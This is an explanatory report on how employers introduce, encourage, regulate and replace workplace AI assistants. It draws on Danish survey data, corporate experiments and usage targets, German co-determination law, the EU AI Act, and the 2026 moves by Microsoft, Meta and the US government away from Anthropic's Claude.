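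Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the measures may reinforce one another, but the figures on who had ever used a chatbot can be explained without that. With no initiative, the odds of use were 41 to 59. Encouragement alone multiplied those odds by about 4.6, training by 3.2 and a company chatbot by 1.9. If each measure had the same effect on the odds when combined with the others, all three together would produce 95% use. The actual figure was 93%.

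An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), gave 47% without encouragement and 83% with it. The 47% is higher than the 41% in the table because it includes workplaces that offered a company chatbot or training but no encouragement.

These employers chose their own policies, so some may have encouraged chatbots because they suited the work. Humlum and Vestergaard compared similar workers in the same occupation, and the pattern held when they controlled for each worker's mix of tasks and for the firm's age, size and productivity. Those three features of a firm, and whether it was privately owned, explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Similar firms had decided differently, which makes the comparison more convincing, though it was not an experiment.

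In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard found that time savings, quality and other reported benefits were 10% to 40% greater when employers encouraged use. This is surprising because encouragement should bring in people who expected to gain little, which should lower the average. Workers may learn more when they can experiment openly and ask colleagues for help. They may also rate a tool more highly because their boss has praised it, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

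Leaving adoption entirely to workers also produced unequal use. Without encouragement, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used a chatbot. The gap was 5 points with encouragement and 3.6 points where firms provided training. An employer that sees few women using the assistant could easily assume they aren't interested when they actually lack training.

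Surveyed workers whose employers banned chatbots reported using them at about a third of the usual rate. This is some of the evidence missing from the debate over whether bans drive use underground. But workers who break a ban have a reason not to admit it, so the actual drop was probably smaller.

Workers saw hardly any of the benefit in their pay. Users reported saving 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour of Denmark's usual 37-hour week, and most spent it on other tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on pay or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and their 2026 estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workers who used chatbots every day, and those whose employers had invested most, did no better. So an employer can't expect people to learn a new assistant in the hope of a raise unless it offers one.

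Chatbots also created new work. Where the employer did nothing, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 17% where it had some initiative. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of the work fell on people who had never used a chatbot, including 10% of teachers who had never used one, mostly because their students did. A rollout plan that counts only the users' time will leave out the work that falls on non-users.

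### Telling people how to use it

An employer can go further and tell workers how to use the assistant. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested this on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. during a day of AI training. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot, and only the instructions differed. The researchers put the employees into 194 pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in its department. Half the pairs could work however they liked, while the others had to meet on a video call, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript.

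Pairs who worked freely averaged 15.6 out of 22, and pairs with the protocol averaged 10.7. Each group had 97 pairs, of which 93 free pairs and 71 protocol pairs handed in a document. Among the 62 protocol pairs that handed in a document and explained how they had worked, 23 couldn't meet at all and 22 followed the instructions as intended. Those 22 still averaged 12.5, against 17.2 for the free pairs who answered the same questions.

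A serious flaw in the experiment is that all the free pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would explain the whole gap only if it were about three times as strong as the largest time-of-day effects psychologists have measured. That calculation doesn't rule out other causes, such as a worse network connection in the afternoon. The scores came from an AI model that favoured long documents, and allowing for length shrinks the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Human graders who didn't know which group a document came from agreed with the model on which group did better. Farach and colleagues all work for Microsoft and had no obvious reason to want a protocol built around Copilot to fail.

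Afterwards, the protocol pairs rated the experience about as highly as the free pairs did, so a manager who asked how the session had gone would not have learned of any problem.

In the afternoon's second task, the protocol group was this time taught to treat Copilot as a thought partner, while the other group learned its features. Among people who handed in a document, those in the protocol group were more likely to get full marks (77% against 62%), but average scores hardly differed. Only 45% of the protocol group handed anything in, against 63% of the other group. If those who handed in nothing would have written weaker documents, the lesson may have had no effect.

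Deciding who picks the assistant doesn't settle who decides how to work with it. An employer can assign Copilot and still let each pair find its own way of writing a plan. If the employer wants a standard procedure, it should first try the procedure with a few teams on an ordinary working day, when calls drop and colleagues are busy, and count how many teams finish it.

### Usage targets

Targets are a blunt way to get people to use an assistant, and people can meet them without doing anything useful. Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and some employees also had an unofficial leaderboard, Kirorank, that ranked them by their activity on Kiro. According to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, some of them set AI agents to do unnecessary tasks to climb it, using computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. Amazon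 shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been an approved tool.

In October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders sent the company's software engineers a memo, published in Terkowitz (2026), *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The leaders call measures such as tokens used (the chunks of text a model processes) and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", mainly because they are disconnected from what matters. Using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. But the leaders also write that these measures have correlated well with results, and they expect this to continue for some time.

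Both statements can be true, because a measure can work well until people try to hit a target for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers' useful AI use has a correlation of 0.6 with the value of their work. Once there is a usage target, some engineers pad their usage. If the padding is unrelated to results and varies between people as much as useful use does, the correlation between total usage and value falls to 0.6 ÷ √2, or about 0.42. If the padding has twice the standard deviation of useful use, the correlation falls to 0.6 ÷ √5, or about 0.27.

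Amazon's leaders attribute the correlation to higher productivity on the teams that have embraced AI most, and to others falling behind. They gave no figures, and some of the correlation could be a selection effect, since capable teams tend to adopt new tools early. The Danish workers who used chatbots daily also believed they were more productive, but their pay didn't change.

The memo's practical advice is better than the metrics because it uses the usage count to identify people to talk to. Managers should look at the 10th percentile of AI use to find out why those people or teams use it so little, and at the 90th to check whether heavy use comes with more finished work. Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current tools should document why and tell their managers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the leaders called this "a finding, not a failing."

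But it is hard to reconcile with the 80% target. If three engineers in a team of ten document that AI doesn't help with their code and so don't use it, the team can reach only 70%. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether usage counts in formal reviews and promotions, so an engineer can't tell whether writing up the finding is safe. People who fear being judged on their AI use will change how much they use it, or overstate or understate their use. Amazon has since adopted a measure that counts engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is harder to inflate than token counts, but an engineer who is honest about not using AI still counts as zero.

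Orders from executives to use AI have a similar weakness. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, told staff that using AI was a "baseline expectation". Osmonbekov reports that by September 2026 Lütke was complaining about "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. An order gets people to use the assistant even on tasks where it makes things worse, and the person who gives the order rarely has to fix the resulting problems.

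Encouraging workers to use an assistant has better evidence behind it than ordering them to use it or setting targets for use, although no study has randomly assigned firms to these approaches. A reasonable employer would encourage use, give everyone paid time to learn, and set targets only for results it wants for their own sake, such as cases closed and not reopened. It might also require everyone to try the assistant once on a real task, since workers gain little by faking such brief training.

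### Managers as gatekeepers

Workers mostly hear about AI from their direct manager, whatever executives announce. That manager decides whether they have time to learn and whether an AI-assisted draft meets with praise or skepticism. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested what changes managers' minds about AI. In November 2025 they randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarized research on AI's productivity benefits, another covered its potential to displace workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

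The productivity video had no significant effect on average. Over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, so there was little room to persuade them, but the video did make managers with little exposure to AI more willing to argue for it. The job-loss video reduced managers' plans to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with about half of the neutral group itself. It also reduced their plans to hire by 0.2 standard deviations, so these managers were cutting back on both rather than planning to replace staff with AI.

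Merritt and colleagues asked managers about their intentions minutes after a video, and intentions can fade within days. They also recruited the managers from an online panel whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than most. Still, the result suggests that an executive who announces a new assistant and a hiring freeze in the same email may lose the support of the people who have to carry out the rollout. Hiding planned job cuts would get the executive a better reception for a while, but the executive would deserve less trust afterwards.

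Managers who slow the introduction of AI assistants because they worry about their teams may have good reason to. In Denmark, though, workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed their hiring or employment relative to others by the end of 2024, even for people early in their careers. That should reassure managers about the chatbots of 2024, but it is weak evidence about agents that can do a day's work.

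### Works councils in Germany

In some countries, workers' representatives can stop a rollout. German employees can elect a works council, which represents them inside the company and is separate from a trade union. On some subjects the council has a right of co-determination, so the employer can't go ahead without its agreement or a conciliation board's decision. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* points out that this goes further than a right to be informed and consulted.

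The Hamburg labour court applied these rules to ChatGPT on 16 January 2024. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a global maker of medical technology let its staff use AI at work voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense. It published guidelines on the intranet and required staff to label work done with AI. The works council asked for a temporary injunction to stop the use and the guidelines, and the court refused.

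SHRM, an American association of human resources managers, describes the court's reasoning. A German works council has a say over rules on conduct and order in the workplace, but not over instructions on how to do the work itself. The court treated the ChatGPT guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, because they provided a new tool and explained how to use it. A works council also has a say over technical devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, but the court held that private ChatGPT accounts weren't such a device, since the company hadn't installed ChatGPT on its equipment. It also rejected the council's argument based on its rights over health protection.

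The law firm SKW Schwarz emphasizes that the case was decided by how the company provided the tool. If a company buys its office workers company ChatGPT accounts, its administrators can see who signed in and when. German courts have long applied the monitoring rule to anything capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the works council can insist on an agreement about who reads the logs and how long the company keeps them. If the company instead lets workers use their own accounts, it can't see any logs, so the council has nothing to negotiate under this rule.

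Workers at the second company have more freedom but less power through their representatives. This follows from the rule's purpose, which is to protect workers from surveillance rather than to give them a voice over AI, and an employer can't see what workers do in a private account. The rule doesn't cover anything else workers might want to negotiate, such as who pays for the subscription, or whether use remains voluntary once colleagues who pay for a better model are finishing first.

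An employer might choose private accounts just to avoid the negotiation, but it would give up control over storage and records. If the text includes customers' personal data, EU data protection law generally requires the company to have a contract with any provider that handles the data on its behalf, and a worker's private account doesn't supply one. Private accounts are therefore defensible mainly for harmless text, where free choice was already the best policy.

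The Hamburg decision came from a court of first instance in summary proceedings, so other courts may decide differently. The company would also have lost some or all of its argument if it had paid for the accounts, required their use or collected usage figures. Within weeks, the University of Hamburg instead gave its staff an AI tool of its own. Zöllner (2024) discusses this case in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*. Public institutions have staff councils under separate laws, and he notes that the federal law has no specific provisions on AI.

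Works councils keep other rights even when they can't block a tool. Since 2021, German law has required employers to inform the council in good time about planned uses of AI in work processes, and it presumes that a council assessing AI needs an outside expert. A separate rule covers guidelines for choosing people, for example in redundancies. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an assistant such as Copilot that only answers questions and helps with drafting typically wouldn't trigger that rule.

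*KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German trade union confederation DGB, describes the way firms introduce AI as often problematic and calls for new, clear rules on co-determination. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, instead sets out the main elements of a voluntary agreement between employer and works council. Such an agreement can cover what the statute misses. It could, for instance, give each worker a budget for one approved assistant, bar managers from seeing individual logs, and let any team ask for a second product.

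### The EU's AI Act

Workers elsewhere in the EU share a smaller set of rights under the AI Act. Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system in the workplace. High-risk systems include software that selects job applicants, evaluates performance or allocates tasks based on people's behaviour. A chatbot that drafts emails is outside this category, so the duty doesn't apply to it, as Covington notes. But the same kind of chatbot may well become high-risk if a manager uses it to score her staff.

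Employers have more time to prepare because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for employment systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Act also has a rule on AI literacy, which took effect on 2 February 2025 and covers ordinary chatbots too. Article 4 originally required organizations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to give their staff sufficient knowledge of AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training, so an employer with a training plan from 2025 should check it against the amended article. Judging by the Danish figures, training seems worthwhile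 whether or not the law requires it.

### Union contracts in the United States

American workplaces don't have works councils, and most private-sector workers have no union. A union's power over AI comes mainly from its contract and from the employer's legal duty to bargain over working conditions. Journalists' union contracts have some of the most specific AI clauses.

Politico's contract with its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect members' work, and to have humans oversee AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI-generated live summaries of political events and gave paying subscribers a tool that wrote reports from Politico's journalism. The union took the dispute to arbitration, and in late 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract.

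The journalists won because their contract already contained the notice clause, and an arbitrator can enforce only what the two sides have signed. The dispute was also about products that management had introduced for readers. A notice clause does not apply when a reporter opens her own chatbot account, which leaves the union in roughly the same position as the Hamburg works council. To cover tools its members choose themselves, a union would need a different clause, such as one protecting reporters who decline to use AI or report errors in it.

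### Who answers for a mistake

A customer who loses money because of an employee's wrong answer can usually claim against the company, whichever AI assistant the employee used, because the employee was doing the company's work. Who chose the assistant matters mostly afterwards, when the company decides whether to blame the employee.

German labour courts divide the loss from an employee's mistake according to how careless the employee was. An employee who was slightly careless normally pays nothing, one who was ordinarily careless pays a share, and one who was grossly careless may have to pay everything. If the employer assigned the assistant, trained people on it and told them to rely on it, a worker who relied on it has a good defence. If the worker pasted a contract into a banned chatbot, breaking the ban counts against them whether or not the answer was right. If the worker chose a permitted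 tool, the case falls in between, and the outcome will probably depend on what the guidelines told them to check.

Two American cases about invented legal citations show how much a firm's rules can matter. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer relied on ChatGPT for a filing that cited court decisions that didn't exist. The judge jointly fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama lawyer did the same at a firm that required approval before anyone used AI for legal research. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, including two who hadn't used ChatGPT but whose names were on filings they hadn't checked. The judge spared the firm because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misconduct.

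A lawyer's duty to the court is personal, so it applies even when the employer assigns the assistant. In most other jobs, the employer can divide responsibility in advance. The organization should answer for what it alone can know or control, including the product's storage terms, permissions and known weaknesses. The worker should answer for the checks that the job description requires. The same division applies when workers choose from an approved list, because the organization has reviewed every tool on it. Workers who choose a tool outside the list also answer for that choice, unless their manager knew about it and benefited from the results.

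This division works only if people have time to make the checks. If a claims handler must send 40 letters an hour and checking each one against the file takes three minutes, checking an hour's letters would take two hours. An employer who sets that quota has decided that nobody will check, and is responsible for any errors even if the handler picked the assistant.

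## Replacing an assistant that workers already use

An employer that replaces an assistant takes away a tool its staff have spent months learning, often for reasons that have little to do with how well the tool suits them. In 2026 Microsoft, Meta and the US government each moved thousands of people off Anthropic's Claude products. Microsoft's researchers had been measuring how its engineers worked with two rival tools shortly before the company withdrew one of them.

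### Microsoft's withdrawal of Claude Code

From late 2025 Microsoft gave certain divisions and individual employees access to Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Thousands had it by December, and the company encouraged even designers and project managers who had never programmed to experiment with it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*. Microsoft also had a similar agent, Copilot CLI (command-line interface), made by its subsidiary GitHub. Microsoft engineers could use a preview before GitHub released the product publicly on 25 February 2026, so for some months many of them could choose between the two agents.

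The Verge reported that Microsoft's engineers favoured Claude Code over the company's own product. In May 2026 Microsoft decided to cancel most of its Claude Code licences and told the affected engineers to move to Copilot CLI. The group that makes Windows, Outlook and Teams had until the end of June to switch. Anthropic's models remained available inside Copilot CLI, so these engineers lost Anthropic's own coding tool but could still use Claude.

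Rajesh Jha, the executive in charge of that group, gave the company's reasons in an internal memo. He called Claude Code an important part of what Microsoft had learned, but said Copilot CLI let the company work directly with GitHub to fit the product to its own code and security requirements. The Verge's sources said there was also a financial reason, because cancelling the licences would lower operating costs as Microsoft began a new financial year after 30 June. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) discusses the decision alongside the case of Uber, which spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months after ranking teams by how much they used them. Microsoft gave Angelo no comment.

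Both reasons could be true, and neither is that Copilot CLI made engineers more productive. Amazon also sells its own coding agent, but it did the opposite that same month and gave its staff access to Claude Code.

Microsoft probably saved less by leaving Claude Code than the number of cancelled licences suggests. Kanchwala reported that by October, Microsoft had cut its projected $1 billion of 2026 spending on internal use of Anthropic's technology by a third. That budget also covers Claude models inside Copilot, and Microsoft still pays when an engineer moves to Copilot CLI and keeps selecting Claude there.

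### Who took up Copilot CLI and who stayed

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used Microsoft's logs and personnel records to study tens of thousands of its engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. They first examined who tried Copilot CLI, leaving out engineers with access to Claude Code so that everyone faced the same decision. They counted an engineer as having stayed if they used the tool on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with their first use.

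| Compared with engineers who had none of this | Odds of trying Copilot CLI | Odds of staying |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks | +216% | +66% |
| Their own manager had used it in the past two weeks | +82% | +22% |
| They had used Copilot in their code editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | 12% to 15% lower |
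| They had been creating two or more code changes a week | +34% | +31% |

An increase of 216% multiplies the odds by 3.16. If 2 in 100 engineers whose colleagues weren't using the tool would try it in a given week, about 6 in 100 would try it where colleagues were already using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether people copied their colleagues or whether similar people simply work near each other. Seniority and years at the company mattered much less, which fits the finding that experience doesn't predict which radiologists gain from AI.

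People who already used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the command-line version but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. When an organization replaces an assistant, staff who still have the old one could easily do the same, trying the new one when asked and then returning to the old one.

The researchers next estimated how much the agents added to output, measured in merged pull requests, which are code changes that have passed review and become part of the product. They forecast how many the engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January would have merged without one. They based the forecast on engineers who never used either agent, combined so that their output tracked the adopters' over the previous 15 months. The adopters merged 24% more changes than forecast, with an uncertainty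 range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that chance could explain.

As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived on 6 October 2025. They found a difference of −1.1%, well within chance, so the adopters had not already been pulling ahead. The check can't rule out something that affected only the adopters in January, such as a product launch. People who took up an agent in its first week were also probably keener than those who came later, so an employer that orders everyone to use one may not see the 24% gain.

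### Whether engineers preferred the less productive tool

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared the two agents, using each engineer's weeks without a tool as the baseline for that engineer's weeks with one. Engineers merged 24.9% more changes in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The margins of error are about two points, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the two.

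If engineers did favour Claude Code, they seem to have favoured the tool that helped them less than half as much. That would not be unusual, since METR's programmers and the UCLA physicians also misjudged how much their tools helped.

But to show that the engineers made such a mistake, a study would have to find that the same people preferred Claude Code and did better with Copilot CLI. This study compared two separate groups and dropped everyone who had used both agents, the only people who could have shown which one they chose and how they did with each. Most of the engineers who used only Copilot CLI had probably never had a Claude Code licence, because Microsoft gave those out by division and by individual, so their results don't show which agent they preferred. The engineers who used only Claude Code may have preferred it, but nobody knows how much they would have merged with Copilot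 CLI. This is the missing number *x* from the invented trial of assistants A and B, which a company can learn only by assigning people the tool they didn't choose.

Comparing each engineer with themselves removes lasting differences in skill, but other differences between the groups remain, such as how many changes they merged to begin with. Suppose the Claude Code users normally merged four changes a week and the Copilot CLI users two. Rises of 11.4% and 24.9% would be about 0.46 and 0.50 extra changes a week, which is practically the same.

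Another is how often they used the tool. The comparison counted a week with one day of use the same as a week with five. Across both agents, the gain was 15% in weeks with three days of use and 50% in weeks with five or more. The Claude Code figure is therefore about what light use of either agent would produce, and the Copilot CLI figure is what heavier use would produce. If Copilot CLI users worked with their agent on more days a week than Claude Code users did, two equally good agents could produce this gap.

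The output measure is also crude. An engineer who has an agent restructure a large test suite might merge one change that week, while a colleague who has it fix ten typos might merge ten. The count doesn't measure quality, and it covers only code kept on Azure DevOps, one of the platforms Microsoft's engineers use. Weeks of heavy use may also have been weeks of easier work, so the researchers report only an association between heavy use and output.

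Murphy-Hill and colleagues were surprised by the result, because public comparisons in early 2026 generally rated Claude Code higher for work that an agent does on its own. They suggest that engineers may have used the two agents for different tasks, in which case the gap partly reflects differences between the tasks. They also suggest that Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's engineers particularly well because its makers belong to the same company and could adapt it to how those engineers work. This second explanation is consistent with Jha's memo, and would mean that the result doesn't apply to a bank or an airline buying the same two products.

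All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They write that they were under no explicit pressure but that their position may have shaped their questions and interpretation. They collected 609 survey responses from people who had attended an internal event about these tools. Several respondents described moving to Copilot CLI afterwards, including one who had "left [Claude Code] behind". These respondents are unlikely to represent the engineers whom The Verge described.

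The study supports the claim that a large group of Microsoft engineers worked well with Copilot CLI, but it doesn't show that the engineers preferred the less productive tool. The first point matters more for the withdrawal. It suggests that the engineers who moved to Copilot CLI in June were moving to a useful tool, though each may have gained or lost from the switch.

The withdrawal could supply better evidence because engineers had to switch whether or not they wanted to. Microsoft could compare their merged changes before and after the switch with those of colleagues who had used Copilot CLI throughout. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study on 29 April, just before the announcement, because people forced to switch would have looked like willing adopters.

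Letting staff use a rival's product first also gave Microsoft more people who could tell it what its own product lacked. The Decoder reported that Copilot CLI still had significant gaps in May. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that Claude Code had changed how programmers work before Microsoft had a quick answer, and he advised against being "in love with what you built" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*).

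### Meta's gradual shift

Meta cut its use of Claude Code but, as far as press reports show, set no general end date. Roughly 60,000 employees used it earlier in 2026 and about 30,000 by October, according to Kanchwala's summary of reporting by The Information. Meta made the cut mostly by nudging people towards Muse Code, its competing product, and MetaCode, a tool it built only for its own staff. It had been on track to spend billions of dollars on AI tools that year, and Claude Code was the most popular of them. *Meta et Microsoft limitent l'utilisation par leurs employés de l'IA « Claude »* also gives cost control as the motive at both companies.

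Nudging has an advantage over a deadline because the people who need the old tool most can keep it longest. If 30,000 people left without being ordered to, they probably lost little by leaving. But a count of users doesn't measure how much work moved. Someone who opened Claude Code once a month counts the same as someone who ran it all day, so if the occasional users left first, the bill may have fallen by much less than half. The figures also don't measure whether the people who left did better or worse afterwards.

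A Microsoft spokesperson said that engineers there remain free to pick other models while the company directs them to GitHub Copilot. This lets them choose the model within Copilot, which does little for engineers who wanted Claude Code itself. Microsoft also limited the choice of models in June, when it restricted staff use of Claude Fable 5 over Anthropic's data retention.

### The US government's order to stop using Claude

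Sometimes an organization has no choice about replacing its assistant. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted use of its models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, objected to their use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, as PBS reported. Nobody in the administration had complained about the quality of Claude's work. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to an enemy.

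The same order affected civilian agencies very differently. At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, according to The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026). An agency leader said that people lost both. Staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, but they didn't have enough time to move their work. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, told NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts and that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

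About 100 Treasury engineers who had used Claude for coding moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and a spokesman described the change as easy, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. There is good reason to believe him, even though the Treasury secretary had ordered the change and a spokesman was unlikely to criticize it. Programmers keep their code in a repository outside the assistant, so it stays in place when they switch. An employee who has built up a project inside a chatbot's own workspace has to move it out before switching.

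Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reported that the State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. StateChat could run on models from several makers, so staff went on using the same chatbot. The FDA kept both Claude and Gemini in its internal tool, Elsa, for a time and asked people to begin exploring Gemini. A portal with several models makes the abrupt removal of one much less disruptive, although users may still get a weaker model, since GPT-4.1 was almost a year old.

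On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, paused the government-wide order, and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's products to its services, according to GSA. That was 27 days after HHS staff had lost their work. On 27 August Lin ruled that the ban and Hegseth's designation were unlawful, chiefly because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had not given it proper notice. The employer's right to choose its tools was not in dispute. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) quotes Lin's view that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

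The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a risk under a second legal rule, and Anthropic challenged that label in Washington. On 25 September an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. As of the latest report, civilian agencies may use Claude, and the Pentagon is still removing it.

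The Pentagon's removal of Claude has gone slowly. Hegseth's six-month deadline was originally 27 August. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a memo of 6 March moved it to 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some military users stalled and others prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute ended.

### Steps for replacing an assistant

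An employer should first ask whether the replacement will pay for itself. Suppose the old assistant costs $150 a month per engineer and the new one $50, which saves $1,200 a year. If each engineer needs ten hours to relearn their habits, and their time costs $100 an hour, the company recovers that cost in ten months. But if the new assistant also slows each engineer by two minutes a day, they lose nearly eight hours a year, worth about $770. The yearly saving then falls to about $430, and recovering the cost takes more than two years, which is longer than most companies will keep the same coding agent.

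#### Finding out what depends on it

The employer needs a list of who uses the assistant and for what, including uses it didn't buy directly. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft, advises contractors to look for Claude inside other companies' software. The Department of Veterans Affairs had Claude in another supplier's security product, which its staff may not have thought of as Claude. The Treasury's published inventory of its AI uses for 2025 didn't mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using it.

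HHS did this step after it had cut off access to Claude. It then told its divisions to identify what relied on Claude and what could replace it, without changing anything yet. That instruction was sensible but should have come first.

#### Notice and overlap

Notice should be long enough for people to learn the new assistant while they still have the old one. METR's first trial gave weak evidence that programmers need about 50 hours with a new tool before they get better with it. At two hours per workday, that takes five weeks, so the month or so that Microsoft allowed was a little short for engineers who had never opened Copilot CLI. Two months of overlap at the prices above would cost an extra $300 per engineer, which pays for itself if it prevents three hours of lost work.

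The overlap needs a fixed end date. Without one, people will probably try the new tool and go back to the old one, as Microsoft's editor users did. The employer should also give the real reason for the change. Engineers who are told that the new assistant is better will test that claim and may find it false, but they can at least understand the change if they are told that the old assistant costs three times as much.

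Whole teams should switch together so that colleagues can keep sharing set-ups and, if the Copilot CLI figures reflect peer influence, encourage one another to stay with the new tool.

If the old assistant has suffered a security breach, the employer can't wait two months to block access. It can do so on the first day, keep the stored work, and have an administrator give people their files. HHS told staff that it had only "temporarily disabled" Claude, and a temporary measure should not cause anyone to lose a project.

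#### Moving saved work and settings

Finished documents are easy to move, but workers also have long chats they return to, saved instructions, shared project folders and agents connected to other systems. The employer should export these in bulk, so that workers don't each have to work out how, and let each team choose what is worth rebuilding. Instructions tuned to one model often work less well on another, so teams should test them on a few past tasks before relying on them. HHS had accepted an offer of Anthropic's products for $1 a year, but the work its staff had built on them was worth far more.

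The organization also needs to keep its records of decisions about customers through the move. When the move is complete, an administrator should remove the old app's access to mailboxes and files.

#### Feedback and exceptions

While both assistants are available, the employer should ask workers where the new one fails rather than ask them to rate it. The FDA employee thought Gemini couldn't replace Claude for study reviews, regulatory writing and programming in R, a language for statistics. The agency could check this complaint by running ten past reviews through both models and having a reviewer mark the results without knowing which model produced them. If Gemini did worse, the agency would know which tasks to protect from the switch, and if it did as well, the sceptics would have a reason to trust it.

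Users also need to learn the new assistant's mistakes. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. Scientific American quotes a researcher who worries that they will keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model makes different ones. The most experienced users face the greatest risk because they have built the most on the old tool. A shared list of the new assistant's errors would help, as would a second reader for important work in the first weeks.

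Some people will have a good case for keeping the old assistant. The Pentagon allows exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical work with no viable alternative, and requires a plan for limiting the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only one official can grant them, CBS News reported. These terms suit a removal for security reasons but are much too strict for one meant to save money.

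In that case the employer can let a team keep the old assistant if the team pays the difference, which at the prices above is $100 a month, or one hour of an engineer's time. A team leader who has to pay that will ask for an exception only for people who save more than an hour a month with the old assistant, so the company doesn't need to judge each request. Every exception should have an end date, because the new assistant will change too.

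#### Checking for unapproved use afterwards

Withdrawing a licence doesn't stop people from using the product. A worker who had the old assistant on a company plan with agreed storage terms can open a free account on a phone the next day. The worker then uses the assistant as before, but the employer has less protection.

The network logs and expense claims that reveal other shadow AI will also reveal this kind. A company large enough for a list experiment should run one before the withdrawal and another three months later, because some staff will have had private accounts all along. A report that IT has removed the software from every machine would not show any of this use, though such a report is roughly what a company needs to meet a compliance deadline like the Pentagon's.

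If workers still go back to the old assistant, the employer should first ask which task they use it for. If several name the same task, either the replacement has a fault that can be fixed or the employer should grant an exception for that task. The employer should give workers this chance to explain before warning them.
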